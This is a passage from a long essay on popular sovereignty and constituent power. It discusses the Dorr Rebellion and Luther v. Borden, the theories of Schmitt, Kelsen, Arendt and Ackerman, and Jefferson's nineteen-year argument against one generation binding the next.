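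The legislature had meanwhile called an official convention, which produced a rival text known as the Freemen's Constitution. Existing voters and anyone who would qualify under the new text could vote on it, so the terms of the official draft, too, helped determine who would decide on it. In March 1842 the voters narrowly rejected it, with Dorr's supporters among those voting against.

On 18 April the reformers elected Dorr governor without an opponent. American Heritage's *1842 one hundred and fifty years ago* gives their slate just over 6,000 votes, less than half the number that had backed the constitution in December. The vote may have fallen because the election was uncontested, or because the charter government had passed severe penalties for taking office under the People's Constitution. Still, it was a bad sign for a government whose only claim to authority was popular support.

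Rhode Island then had two governments. On 3 May Dorr's legislature, with 66 of its 80 representatives present, met in an unfinished foundry in Providence because the State House was closed to it. Arthur May Mowry, in his 1901 history *The Dorr War*, criticises the legislature's timidity. Three-quarters of the representatives opposed seizing the State House, and the legislature left the old government's judges in office. After two days it adjourned until July, and it never met again. On 4 May the charter legislature met in Newport under Governor Samuel Ward King and declared that an insurrection existed. On the same day both governors wrote to President John Tyler. Tyler promised to support King if necessary, but privately advised him to offer an amnesty and call a new convention.

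On the night of 17 May Dorr took about 230 men and two old cannon to seize the state arsenal in Providence. His father, brother and uncle were among the defenders. The cannon failed to fire, and Dorr fled the state. He came back in June to reconvene his legislature in the village of Chepachet, but few of its members turned up. The charter government declared martial law on 25 June and sent nearly 3,000 militia, and Dorr dismissed his small force before they arrived. The charter government then called another convention, whose constitution took effect in May 1843. Black men gained the vote in the process, after a special referendum. In 1844 a court convicted Dorr of treason and sentenced him to life in prison, but he served only twenty months.

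### What the Supreme Court declined to decide

On 29 June 1842 militiamen broke into the house of Martin Luther, a supporter of Dorr, to arrest him. Luther sued them for trespass. They answered that they had acted under martial law, and he replied that the people had already replaced the government that declared it. He offered to prove this with the original ballots and the lists of voters. The trial court refused to hear the evidence, and the case went to the Supreme Court as *Luther v. Borden* (text at Justia).

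Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted in 1849 that the people of each state are sovereign and may change their government "at their own pleasure". He declined to decide whether the people of Rhode Island had done so. One of his reasons was the problem of the electorate. To count a majority, a court would first need to know who was entitled to vote, and it had no law to tell it except the one that limited the vote to landowners. Judges could apply that law or invent another, and Taney thought that inventing one was not their job. (His own summary of the People's Constitution says that it gave the vote to every adult male citizen with the required residence, leaving out the word "white".)

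Taney also argued that no state court could rule against the government that appointed its judges. A court that found its own government void would cease to be a court, so if it ruled at all it would have to uphold that government. This closely resembles Sieyès's argument that a constituted body cannot judge a dispute about its own existence. A federal court did not face that problem, but Taney held that it had to follow the state courts on a question of state law. He added that different juries might disagree about the vote, and that a ruling for Luther would have made a year of taxes, salaries and criminal sentences unlawful.

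Taney assigned the question to the political branches. The federal Constitution guarantees each state a republican form of government, and he reasoned that Congress must decide which government is the established one before it can decide whether that government is republican. Congress had also authorised the president to send militia against an insurrection, and to do so he must know who the lawful governor is. An encyclopedia entry, *Luther v. Borden 7 Howard (48 U.S.) 1 (1849)*, traces to this case the doctrine of political questions, under which courts leave certain disputes to elected officials.

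The Court's restraint still affected the dispute, because upholding the judgment for the militiamen meant treating the charter government as lawful. Taney noted that Tyler's recognition of King had ended the armed resistance. In Rhode Island, then, the answer to Jennings's question of who decides who the people are was the president, who acted with federal troops in reserve and without counting any ballots.

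### Schmitt and Kelsen

Carl Schmitt argued that a people can act without rules. In *Constitutional Theory* (1928) he described the people as a political unity that exists before its constitution, whose members know that they belong together and want to exist as a state. A constitution is their decision about what form that existence should take, and it is valid because they willed it, without any norm having to authorise their will. He thought that the people express themselves most naturally by acclamation, when an assembled crowd shouts its approval or disapproval, and he distrusted the secret ballot because it separated them into private individuals. Schmitt drew heavily on Sieyès, but Niesen rejects his interpretation, because a nation that cannot commit itself for ever to one procedure can still use procedures.

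Schmitt avoids the paradox by assuming that the people already form a political unity. When two crowds shout for different things, someone has to decide which is the people, and in practice this tends to be the leader who assembled the crowd he prefers. Providence had such crowds in May 1842. Even a hostile newspaper counted at least 1,600 men marching with Dorr's legislature on 3 May, while the charter's supporters also claimed to be the majority. Two groups about to fight each other are hard to describe as one political unity. A follower of Schmitt could wait to see who won and then call that side's will the decision of the people, but this would only describe the victory in different words.

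Hans Kelsen was more open about the role of success. Under his founding norm, lawyers follow a constitution that people by and large obey. If revolutionaries set up a new order and officials and citizens generally follow it, lawyers have to presuppose a new founding norm. If the attempt fails, the old norm still holds and the revolutionaries are guilty of treason. Kelsen did not need to identify the people, because he asked only whether the new order was generally obeyed.

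Kelsen's theory fits Rhode Island almost exactly. Dorr's government passed laws that hardly anyone had to obey, left the old courts in place and collapsed within two months. A court then convicted him of treason. If he had captured the State House in May and held it, the People's Constitution would have been valid under Kelsen's theory, and King's supporters would have been the rebels.

Critics complain that this theory makes a revolution legal just because it succeeds. In Pakistan, President Iskander Mirza abolished the constitution and declared martial law on 7 October 1958. The Supreme Court relied on Kelsen's theory to uphold the new order later that month, and did not overrule that decision until 1972. Kelsen could reply that he was describing how lawyers reason and had never said that a valid legal order deserves anyone's obedience. This defence works, but Dorr wanted to know whether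 his 13,944 votes had given him a right to govern, and his defeat does not settle that question.

### Arendt on towns and promises

Hannah Arendt thought the American founders escaped the paradox because they never had to start from unorganised individuals. In *On Revolution* (1963) she pointed out that the colonists already governed themselves in townships, counties and assemblies. These bodies sent delegates upwards, so those who wrote the new constitutions held their authority from organised groups that existed before the revolution and continued through it. The groups rested on mutual promises, such as the Mayflower Compact of 1620, in which settlers bound themselves together as a political body. She thought the French revolutionaries had no comparable bodies to draw on, and that Sieyès put an imaginary national will in their place.

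Massachusetts is good evidence for Arendt, since the towns there demanded the convention, elected it and debated its draft. But somebody also had to decide who belonged to each town. The promises on which Arendt bases the founding also leave out everyone who was not asked to make them, including women, slaves and the people who already lived on the land. In *Declarations of independence*, Honig (1991) objects that Arendt wanted the founding to rest on promises alone and carelessly played down the Declaration's appeals to God and self-evident truth, which do not depend on anyone's agreement. Honig prefers Derrida's view that a founding needs such appeals even though they cannot achieve what the founders want them to.

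Arendt's account also gives no clear answer when local bodies divide. Rhode Island's reformers had associations in many towns, and their voters met town by town under moderators and clerks. In one sense they were organising themselves by agreement, which she admired. But the charter government had the official town meetings, some of them much older. Her account is more useful for explaining why Dorr failed. She held that power exists only while people keep acting together, and his supporters stopped doing so. Nearly 14,000 men voted for the constitution, but just over 6,000 voted for its officers, and only a few legislators came to Chepachet.

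### Lindahl on acceptance in retrospect

If a people cannot authorise its founders in advance, it might do so afterwards. Hans Lindahl, a legal philosopher, developed this answer in a 2007 essay on constituent power and collective identity. He argues that somebody always has to say "we" first, on behalf of a group that has not authorised it. Whether this was the act of a people depends on whether those addressed come to see themselves as members of the group and use the powers the constitution gives them, by voting, suing or standing for office. If they do, they make it true in retrospect that the founders spoke for them.

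In both Lindahl's account and Derrida's, the people's authority arrives late, but Derrida, as Critical Legal Thinking presents him, thinks it never fully arrives. Matthews regards this as an advantage, because nobody can then end the argument by claiming to have the people definitively on their side.

The trouble with retrospective acceptance is that rulers can produce it. A person who votes under a constitution may accept it, or may have no other election to vote in, and we cannot tell which from the reported turnout in Guinea-Bissau in 2026. Acceptance would count only if people could have refused it without serious danger, so the theory still needs rules about free speech, fair voting and opposition. It also doesn't help anyone who has to choose a side at the time, before there is any evidence of acceptance.

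The People's Constitution never had the acceptance Lindahl requires. By the time of *Luther v. Borden*, however, both sides agreed that the people had adopted the constitution of 1843, and Luther's lawyers claimed only that the People's Constitution had been in force in 1842. But the charter government had written the rules for adopting the 1843 constitution after driving its opponents out of the field and arresting more than 260 people. The opponents' later acceptance is some evidence in that constitution's favour, but much weaker evidence than if they had been free to organise against it.

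### Dyzenhaus on doing without the concept

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues that searching for the people's founding act is a mistake because constituent power adds nothing to a good account of legality. In his view, a legal order's authority depends on how it governs. Its rules must be public and reasonably stable, officials must obey them too, and people must be able to challenge official acts before independent judges. A founding will is neither necessary for that authority nor a substitute for these standards.

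On this approach, the important event in *Luther v. Borden* is the militia's entry into Luther's house. Justice Levi Woodbury, the only dissenter, agreed with Taney that the Court could not choose between the two governments. He dissented on martial law because he thought the legislature had no power to impose it on the whole state. That question concerns how a government may treat the people under it, and judges could consider it without first deciding who had won the vote of December 1841.

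Dyzenhaus's approach is less helpful on the grievance that started the rebellion. The landowning rule was public, stable and enforced by the courts, yet it kept most white men in the state from voting. Dyzenhaus can reply that real legality includes treating people as equals, and that the rule failed this test. But the legislature had refused for years to change the rule, and the charter had no amendment procedure. Someone still had to have the authority to replace the charter, and Dorr claimed that the people had it.

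## How does Ackerman tell a decision of the people from ordinary politics?

Thomas Dorr had a mass movement, a written constitution and nearly 14,000 votes, but he never proved that the people of Rhode Island had acted. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, has spent more than thirty years working out what would count as proof. In the three volumes of *We the People* (1991, 1998 and 2014), he argues that Americans have changed their fundamental law several times without following the rules for amending it. In his view, the political struggle behind each change shows whether the people made it. He calls these changes constitutional moments, although each took years.

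Dorr's claim fails Ackerman's test. In *De-Schooling Constitutional Law*, a 2014 reply to his critics, Ackerman writes that leaders and crowds can earn the right to speak for the people only together, by winning a series of elections against opponents who have a fair chance of beating them. Dorr's opponents stayed away from the vote on his constitution, and nobody ran against him for governor.

### Dualist democracy

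Ackerman calls the United States a dualist democracy because he thinks it has two kinds of politics. Most of the time, citizens are busy with their own lives and vote without much thought, and the winners may govern but may not change the constitution. On rare occasions, a large part of the public argues about a fundamental question for years and reaches a considered judgment. Ackerman calls this higher lawmaking, and he thinks politicians speak for the people only when it happens. The Supreme Court then protects the result from later politicians who have won only ordinary elections. Sherry (1992) explains in *The Ghost of Liberalism Past*, a critical review of the first volume, that in Ackerman's theory an ordinary election gives nobody a mandate to speak for the people.

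Sieyès also separated constitution-making from everyday government, but he wanted the nation to elect special representatives for the task. Ackerman lets presidents and members of Congress do it while they hold ordinary office, so he needs some other way to tell when they are acting for the people.

Ackerman's first volume set three standards: depth, breadth and decisiveness. Supporters must have thought seriously about the change, they must greatly outnumber its opponents, and their proposal must be able to beat each plausible alternative in a straight contest. Even a landslide may not show that a proposal meets the last standard, because American presidential elections usually offer only two serious choices. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters want a radical reform, with a mild one as their second choice. Another 25 prefer the mild reform, then the radical one, and 35 want no change but prefer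 the mild reform to the radical one. A radical candidate who faces only a defender of the status quo wins by 65 to 35, even though 60 voters would have chosen the mild reform over the radical one.

Under Article V of the Constitution, two-thirds of both houses of Congress usually propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it. Ackerman agrees that changing a constitution should be hard, but in *The Living Constitution* (2007) he objects that the Framers designed this procedure for people who thought of themselves first as New Yorkers or Georgians. He argues that Americans have since come to see themselves as one nation and have found national ways to make higher law.

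Barnett, a libertarian constitutional scholar, rejects amendment outside Article V and doubts that a majority can ever be "the people" while anyone dissents. Ackerman replies that Barnett bases this view on the opinions in *Chisholm v. Georgia*, a 1793 Supreme Court case that the founding generation promptly overturned by amendment. That may answer Barnett's historical argument, but it doesn't help the ten settlers in the earlier example, whose neighbours voted away a promise made to them.

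### The five phases

Ackerman divides successful higher lawmaking into five phases: signalling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating. He sets them out in his 2006 lectures, published as *The Living Constitution*, in a passage that emptywheel's *This Is Not A Constitutional Moment* (2026) quotes.

In the signalling stage, a movement gains enough support, often by winning the presidency or Congress, to force a fundamental question on to the national agenda. It must then propose something definite, such as an amendment or a set of statutes that existing doctrine forbids. Another branch of government usually resists, and the public sees from the conflict how much is at stake. At the triggering election, voters choose between the two sides. If the reformers win decisively, they press the resisting branch, which ratifies the change by giving way. Consolidation follows when the reformers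 win again, their main opponents stop trying to undo the change, and the courts build it into their decisions.

Ackerman's scheme requires a proposal to survive several elections and the opposition of officials who have power of their own, rather than reach fixed thresholds as Article V does. This makes a sudden change of mood less likely to succeed, but nobody announces whether a proposal has passed.

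### The Founding

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, could be changed only if Congress agreed and every state legislature confirmed the change, as Landry (1992) notes in *Ackermania!*. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 were commissioned to revise the Articles. They wrote a new constitution instead and declared that it would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it. They also bypassed the state legislatures by asking each state to hold a special convention. Ackerman compares this to the drafters of a European constitution announcing that eighteen of the Union's twenty-five members could bring it into force, whatever the treaties required.

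James Madison defended the breach in *The Federalist*, the newspaper essays that argued for ratification. He wrote that in great changes of government "forms ought to give way to substance", and that the people's approval would cure earlier irregularities.

The adoption of the Constitution fits the phases fairly well. The call for a convention was the signal, and the Philadelphia text was the proposal. State legislatures triggered the decision by agreeing to hold conventions, although in Pennsylvania a crowd dragged two absent assemblymen into the chamber to make a quorum. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. Rhode Island, which had sent nobody to Philadelphia, held out until May 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

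Scholars dispute whether any of this was illegal. Jack Balkin notes in Balkinization's *Bruce 3.0* (2014) that Akhil Amar, a colleague of his and Ackerman's at Yale, considers the adoption of the Constitution entirely lawful. Amar treats the Articles as a treaty between sovereign states, which were free to leave because others had broken it. The Constitution bound only the states that ratified it, which supports his view, but the nine states were also dissolving a union that the Articles had called perpetual.

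Sherry accepts that the Founders acted illegally but denies that they meant others to do the same. In her view, they wrote Article V so that later generations could change the Constitution without another revolution. Ackerman answers that the Articles of Confederation expressly excluded every other method of amendment, while Article V does not. Sherry's argument is stronger, because people who set out a procedure in detail usually expect others to follow it, and the lack of an express exclusion is weak evidence that the Founders didn't.

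### Reconstruction

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, became law in December 1865 after new governments in eight former Confederate states had ratified it. That month, Congress refused to seat the representatives those states had elected. In June 1866 it proposed the Fourteenth Amendment, which made nearly everyone born in the country a citizen and promised everyone the equal protection of the laws. Ten of the eleven former Confederate states rejected it, which was enough to defeat it. In March 1867 Congress placed all ten under military authority and made ratification a condition of their return to Congress.

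Ackerman concludes that if the Thirteenth Amendment is legal, the Fourteenth cannot be. If the southern governments were competent to ratify the Thirteenth, they could also reject the Fourteenth, and Congress had no right to threaten them until they ratified it. The federal government counted southern ratifications for both amendments, which weakens the possible defense that only the states that had stayed in the Union should count.

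Ackerman wants to keep the Fourteenth Amendment, and he thinks its authority came from the national elections of 1864, 1866 and 1868. President Andrew Johnson opposed the amendment and campaigned against its supporters in 1866, but voters elected a Republican majority large enough to override his vetoes. The House impeached him in 1868. He escaped conviction by one vote, and by then he had largely stopped obstructing Congress. The Republican candidate, Ulysses Grant, won the presidency that November.

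Republicans could have lost these elections in the North. But voters in the ten southern states had chosen no members of the Congress that dictated terms to them, so the elections only partly met Ackerman's requirement of a fair fight. The best defence of Congress is that the state legislatures that rejected the amendment represented only white voters. Congress used force when it let Black men vote for new state governments in 1867, but it also made the southern electorate far more representative. Whether Congress coerced the people of the South or consulted them for the first time depends on who counts as the people, which an election cannot settle.

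### The New Deal

Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency in 1932, during the Depression. He and Congress then passed the New Deal, a set of laws that regulated industry and farming much more closely than the Supreme Court's doctrine allowed. The Court struck down two of the most important laws in 1935 and 1936. In the 1936 election, Roosevelt's opponent, Alf Landon, attacked him for constitutional radicalism, but Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states.

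In February 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each sitting justice over seventy who declined to retire, up to a maximum of six. On 29 March, while senators were still debating this court-packing plan, the Court upheld a state minimum-wage law by five votes to four. It had rejected a similar law ten months earlier, but this time Justice Owen Roberts voted the other way. In April the Court upheld a federal labour law as well. The Senate killed the plan in July, but by then Roosevelt hardly needed it. By 1941 he had appointed seven of the nine justices, and the text of the Constitution had not changed.

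In Ackerman's scheme, the 1932 election was the signal, the early statutes were the proposal, and the 1936 election was the trigger. The Court's retreat ratified the change. Wendell Willkie, who ran against Roosevelt in 1940, promised to stop appointing New Deal justices, and in Ackerman's view his defeat helped consolidate the new order.

The court-packing plan fits this account awkwardly. Roberts cast his vote in the minimum-wage case at a private meeting of the justices in December 1936, about seven weeks before Roosevelt announced the plan, so the election could explain that vote but the plan can't. The Senate's refusal to pass the plan is a bigger problem. Roosevelt's party held more than three-quarters of the seats, and if voters had just authorised a constitutional revolution, we might expect their senators to have helped him complete it. Perhaps the senators saw no need once the Court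 had given way. They may also have supported the New Deal without wanting to change how the country makes higher law.

### The civil rights era

In his first volume, Ackerman did not count the civil rights revolution as a constitutional moment. He read *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, as an application of New Deal principles, and wrote that a court acting as a prophet was inconsistent with dualist democracy. By 2014 he had changed his mind and counted the civil rights revolution as a constitutional moment.

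In Ackerman's third volume, as summarised in *Judicial Popular Constitutionalism* (Donnelly, 2015), *Brown* is the signal and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination by employers, hotels and restaurants, is the proposal. Senator Barry Goldwater, who voted against the Act because he thought it unconstitutional, lost that year's presidential election to Lyndon Johnson by a landslide. Congress then passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and the Supreme Court rejected the challenges to these laws. Richard Nixon, elected in 1968, consolidated the change by accepting it. Ackerman credits him with breaking southern resistance to school desegregation by the autumn of 1970.

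The scheme now has six steps, because Ackerman puts a period of further legislation and a ratifying election between the triggering election and consolidation. Balkin lists several other changes. A court can now give the signal. The main results of the civil rights revolution are statutes, whereas earlier moments produced amendments or judicial decisions. Ackerman had once suggested that a constitutional moment should last no more than about a decade, but this one took twenty years. The illegal act that earlier moments involved is also hard to find. Balkin says that Ackerman now treats the civil rights revolution as a "constitutional solution", a smaller change within the New Deal order.

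Ackerman's most detailed evidence that Congress knowingly made higher law concerns the poll tax, a fee for voting that southern states used to keep Black citizens from the polls. The Twenty-Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1964, banned it in federal elections only. Its leading sponsor was Spessard Holland, a segregationist senator from Florida, and the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation, opposed it in Congress. The NAACP feared that if even this modest step took an amendment, southerners would demand one for every larger reform. When Congress soon took up the Voting Rights Act, Holland and his allies did argue that banning poll taxes in state elections needed another amendment. Congress disagreed and told the attorney general to challenge those taxes in court, and the Supreme Court struck them down in 1966.

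The episode shows that Congress chose not to use Article V. But members could have done so because they thought the Constitution already allowed them to act. Balkin also argues that if such a statute had the force of an amendment, Congress could not repeal the Voting Rights Act by an ordinary vote, and the Supreme Court could not have struck down part of it in 2013, as it did in *Shelby County v. Holder*. Hardly anyone except Ackerman has drawn that conclusion.

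### What the voters knew

Balkin mainly objects that people can't amend a constitution without knowing it. Roosevelt told the public that he was restoring the Framers' original design, which the Court had betrayed. If voters believed him, they chose to keep the Constitution, not change it. For the civil rights era, Balkin finds no public statement by any official that an amendment outside Article V was under way. Some of Ackerman's evidence comes from a draft opinion that the Court never published.

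In a post for Balkinization's *For the Symposium on Bruce Ackerman, We The People, Volume Three* (2014), Ackerman replied that formal amendments do not guarantee an informed public either, since surveys find that few Americans know the basic rules of their government. The Twenty-Fourth Amendment attracted little notice, while Johnson proposed the Voting Rights Act on television to an audience of 70 million. Ackerman also thinks Balkin listens too much to the winners. Landon, Willkie and Goldwater warned that the Constitution was at stake, and voters rejected them.

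This shows that many voters knew they were making an important constitutional choice. But an amendment also takes a question away from later majorities, and Ackerman has not shown that voters meant to do that. A person could have voted for Johnson in 1964 because she wanted the Civil Rights Act, without supposing that her vote would stop Congress from amending the Act in 1994. In a campaign over a formal amendment, voters can at least see that consequence if they look.

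### A scheme drawn from its own cases

Ackerman drew his phases from the same events he uses them to identify as decisions of the people, so it is not surprising that those events qualify. Sherry's review lists four phases, the 2006 lectures have five and the third volume has six. Another contributor to the Balkinization symposium, Or Bassok, notes that the list reflects what happened to occur in American history, and that a different set of phases might confer legitimacy just as well.

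Ackerman answers that lawyers always draw rules from precedents. Presidents, Congresses and courts have tested one another's claims to a mandate since Thomas Jefferson's election in 1800, and he says he is describing that practice rather than inventing it. The method is reasonable if the precedents can also rule out some claims. The civil rights example counts against him, because he first excluded it and then changed his scheme to include it.

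Ackerman's treatment of the War on Poverty, Johnson's programme of aid to the poor, is better evidence of his discipline. As a philosopher, he has argued for large transfers of wealth to the poor, so he had good reason to find a constitutional moment there. He grants that Johnson gave the signal. But George McGovern asked for an anti-poverty mandate in 1972 and lost heavily, and Ackerman concludes that the people never gave one.

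### Knowing in time

Ackerman's standards are most useful to historians, but judges have to decide cases while the struggle is still going on. Sherry calls the result "winner's history". Until a movement has finally won or lost, nobody can know whether judges who carry out its programme are obeying the people or usurping their power. Bassok agrees that the change becomes visible only decades later.

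Ackerman proposes to solve this with a new law. A second-term president could put a constitutional proposal to the voters if Congress approved it by suitable majorities. If a supermajority of voters supported it at each of the next two presidential elections, courts would treat it as equal to an amendment. Everyone would then know what the vote was about and when the process was over. This law would meet Sherry's objection and most of Balkin's, but Congress has never adopted it. His proposal also suggests that he does not fully trust his phases as a guide for the future.

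### Illegality and success

Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* describes the theory more bluntly. A party proposes statutes that the Constitution does not permit, voters put it in power, it carries out its programme and the opposition gives up. On this account, a constitutional moment looks like a breach of the rules that opponents failed to stop, and Ackerman looks close to Kelsen, who held that a revolution makes valid law if people obey it.

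Kelsen would accept a new order whether people obeyed it from conviction or fear, but Ackerman requires repeated victories at the polls. A general who seized power and held it for thirty years would still fail Ackerman's test. Ackerman's own cases do not always meet this requirement. He writes that Congress used military governments to "ram" the Fourteenth Amendment through southern legislatures before the voters returned to the polls in 1868. If the Republicans had lost that year, the same acts would have been part of a failed seizure of power.

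Even a perfect test of who made a decision could not show that the decision was just. Levinson notes in *Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution* that Ackerman says that, if he were a judge, he would uphold a properly adopted amendment that made Christianity the state religion and banned the public worship of other gods. Ackerman accepts this as a consequence of letting the people rule.

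### The Reagan revolution

Ackerman counts the attempts by Ronald Reagan and Newt Gingrich to change the Constitution as a series of failed constitutional moments. Reagan won the presidency in 1980 with the message that government was the problem, and he won again in 1984 with 49 of the 50 states. Like Roosevelt, he tried to change the Constitution through appointments to the Supreme Court, but in 1987 the Senate rejected his nominee, Robert Bork, a judge with a bold and well-known legal philosophy. Gingrich, who led the Republicans to control of the House in 1994, renewed the attempt by shutting down the government and lost public support.

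Sherry doubts that Reagan lost. The Senate confirmed Anthony Kennedy in Bork's place, and Reagan's successor appointed David Souter and Clarence Thomas. She considered all three conservative, though Souter's later record did not bear this out. She also points out that Bork had accepted the New Deal's expansion of federal power, so his defeat was hardly a vote to keep it. Balkin believes that a new constitutional order did begin in the 1980s and that the Court's later decisions reflect it.

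Ackerman has a good answer to part of this. After the Senate rejected Robert Bork, presidents of both parties chose Supreme Court nominees who kept quiet about their ambitions, and he thinks a movement that hides its programme at confirmation hearings cannot claim that the public approved it. By this standard, the Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion resulted more from appointments than from any public mandate. But the same complaint applies to Roosevelt, who told voters he was not changing the Constitution. Ackerman's test can reject a contested claim, but here the answer depends heavily on which confirmation battle one treats as decisive.

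### Revolutions in other countries

In *Revolutionary Constitutions* (2019), Ackerman turned to countries such as India, South Africa, Poland and Iran, where a movement from outside the government overthrew or displaced the old regime. In the pattern he describes, people spend years opposing the regime, often at great personal sacrifice. Their leaders then take power and write the movement's principles into a constitution. When those leaders die or retire, their successors lack the same standing, and politicians and judges compete to be the guardians of the revolution. If the judges establish themselves in that role, the constitution has a better chance of lasting.

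Timing matters a great deal in Ackerman's account. India's Congress party adopted a constitution in 1949, while Jawaharlal Nehru and other leaders of the independence movement were still in charge. Poland's Solidarity movement broke up after 1989 before it had produced one, and the country completed its new constitution only in 1997, under a president who had been a Communist minister. Ackerman thinks this left Polish judges with less revolutionary authority to draw on when a nationalist government attacked them after 2015.

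He also distinguishes revolutions from two other routes to a constitution. In Britain, insiders made timely concessions to popular movements, and in Spain, elites negotiated a settlement while most people stood aside. The comparison shows that his American phases are not a universal test. Provincial legislators, whom only a minority of adults could elect, chose India's constituent assembly, so the assembly's claim to speak for the people rested largely on the long struggle for independence. Relying on mobilisation is also dangerous. Millions of Iranians supported the revolution of 1979, but its constitution gave unelected clerics the power to overrule the officials they elected.

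### A president who claims a mandate

Suppose a president wins one election, announces that the people have authorised him to remake the constitution, and starts to do so by decree. Under Ackerman's scheme, he has at most given a signal. Even if he won by a landslide, Congress and the courts may resist him without defying the people, and he must win again on a definite proposal before he can ask them to give way.

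Bassok worries that the third volume weakens the advice. He asks why a presidential decree with enough public support could not change the constitution if a landmark statute can. He compares such a decree to the acclamation that Schmitt admired. Ackerman replies that the civil rights laws took decades of conflict among three branches, which is very different from a crowd shouting its approval. That distinguishes those laws from a decree, but a president could still cite Roosevelt's example and call hostile judges merely the next obstacle. Ackerman's scheme could not stop him, because it works only if other officials are willing to resist and elections remain fair. Ackerman himself warned in *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010) that the modern presidency makes such power grabs easier.

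The question became topical when Donald Trump claimed an "unprecedented and powerful mandate" after the election of November 2024. He had won 49.8% of the popular vote, compared with about 61% for Roosevelt in 1936 and for Johnson in 1964. In January 2025 he challenged the usual reading of the Fourteenth Amendment by ordering officials to stop recognising the citizenship of children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. However judges rule on the order, it and a single election do not amount to a decision of the people by Ackerman's standards.

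In January 2026 the political commentary blog emptywheel used Ackerman's theory to argue that the United States was not in a constitutional moment. The older disagreement between Balkin and Ackerman is a better guide to what is in dispute. Balkin holds that a conservative order has been in place since the 1980s. If so, a president could present some of his changes as extensions of principles that voters had already endorsed. Ackerman holds that earlier claims to that endorsement failed, in which case the president would have to win it from the beginning.

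The congressional elections of November 2026 are the first nationwide test of Trump's programme since he returned to office. Because the Constitution bars him from a third term, someone else would have to face the next presidential test in 2028, even after a clear victory.

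## Can one generation bind the next to its constitution?

Everyone who voted for the Irish constitution in July 1937 was at least twenty-one, so any of them still alive today are at least 110. The people who now live under it have never voted on it as a whole. Even a founding that met all of Ackerman's standards would raise the dead hand problem, which is the question of why rules that outlast their founders should bind people who had no part in making them. The problem is more serious for a constitution than for ordinary laws, because a living majority may be unable to repeal a constitutional rule it rejects.

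### Jefferson's argument

Thomas Jefferson was the American minister in Paris when the United States adopted its Constitution. Conner (2025), in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, recounts that he discussed the text there in 1788 with Thomas Paine and the Marquis de Lafayette, who called their meeting a "convention of our own". The following year Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, dated 6 September 1789, claimed that nobody on either side of the Atlantic had ever asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought he could prove that it has none:

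1. The earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", and the dead have no rights or powers over it. (Usufruct is the right to use something and take its produce without owning it outright.)
2. When a man dies, his land reverts to society. His heirs and creditors receive it only because that society's law gives it to them, so he has no natural right to burden it with his debts.
3. A generation has no more rights than the individuals in it, so it cannot burden the land after its death either.
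4. No higher society exists whose law could pass one generation's obligations on to the next. By nature, the two are like independent nations.
5. Government deals only with persons and property, and the living are masters of both.

Jefferson concluded that a constitution lasts only as long as the people whose will made it, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right".

Jefferson was mainly worried about public debt. He imagined that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much in Genoa that the interest equalled the whole rent of the land of France. The French of 1789 would not have to leave the country and hand it over to the Genoese, he argued, because their right to the soil came from nature and not from the two kings.

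The example is persuasive, but it involves a ruinous debt for which the French got nothing, whereas a constitution may be useful to the people who inherit it. Comparing generations to independent nations is also weak, because parents and their grown children live under the same laws at the same time, while France and Genoa can more or less ignore each other. Jefferson knew that generations overlap, so he needed a mortality table.

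### Nineteen years

Jefferson's figures gave a person of twenty-one another 34 years on average, so a constitution could last 34 years if a whole generation came of age on one day and died on another. But people die and come of age every day, so Jefferson set the limit at the point when a majority of the adults alive at the founding are dead.

He took a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages. The size and age structure of this society never change. The adults of today who are still alive in ten years will therefore be as numerous as the people who are now thirty-one or older. If *N*(*x*) is the number of people aged *x* or over, a constitution lasts for the number of years *t* at which

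*N*(21 + *t*) = ½ *N*(21).

Jefferson worked this out as 18 years and 8 months, and rounded it up to 19 years.

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the death rates needed to repeat Jefferson's calculation. With 100,000 births a year and those rates, 5,812,874 people would be twenty-one or over and 2,907,925 would be fifty-one or over. The second number is almost exactly half the first, so Jefferson's term is now 30 years. Starting from eighteen, the present voting age, makes it a little over 31.

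| | Jefferson, 1789 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Births a year in the model society | 23,994 | 100,000 |
| People aged 21 or over | 348,417 | 5,812,874 |
| Average years left at age 21 | 34 | 58.8 |
| Years until half of those people are dead | 18 years 8 months | 30 |

On these figures, every American law passed before the autumn of 1996, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964, would have expired unless Congress had re-enacted it. The 30 years are approximate because birth rates vary and people immigrate. In a fast-growing country, such as the United States of 1789, new adults would outnumber the surviving founders well before half the founders had died.

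Jefferson's rule does not fully achieve what he wanted. A woman who turns twenty-one a week after the founding would spend nearly 30 years under a constitution she never voted on. By the end of the term, half the adults in the model society would be in her position. If a constitution is mere force over people who did not make it, it was force over her from the start. Jefferson can reply that a majority must be able to bind a minority, but he then has to explain why she must accept a majority that voted before she could.

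### Why a power of repeal is not enough

Jefferson anticipated the objection that people who can repeal their constitution are as free as people whose constitution expires. He replied that offering repeal as an equivalent already concedes the right he was arguing for. He also denied that repeal is equivalent. He thought it would be if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but he argued that the people cannot assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them.

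Suppose 60 of 100 voters want to abolish a hereditary upper house, but doing so requires that house's consent. If the voters have only a power of repeal, its members can refuse and keep their seats forever. If the constitution expires after nineteen years, as Jefferson proposed, the upper house disappears unless enough people agree to bring it back. The same obstacles exist in both cases, but under Jefferson's plan they hinder those who want to keep the old rule.

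This is the best part of the letter, because it does not depend on usufruct or on what the dead can own. The argument is stronger when a constitution is harder to repeal. It applies much less to a majority that can amend its constitution within a few years than to Dorr's supporters in Rhode Island, who had almost no power of repeal.

### Madison's three classes

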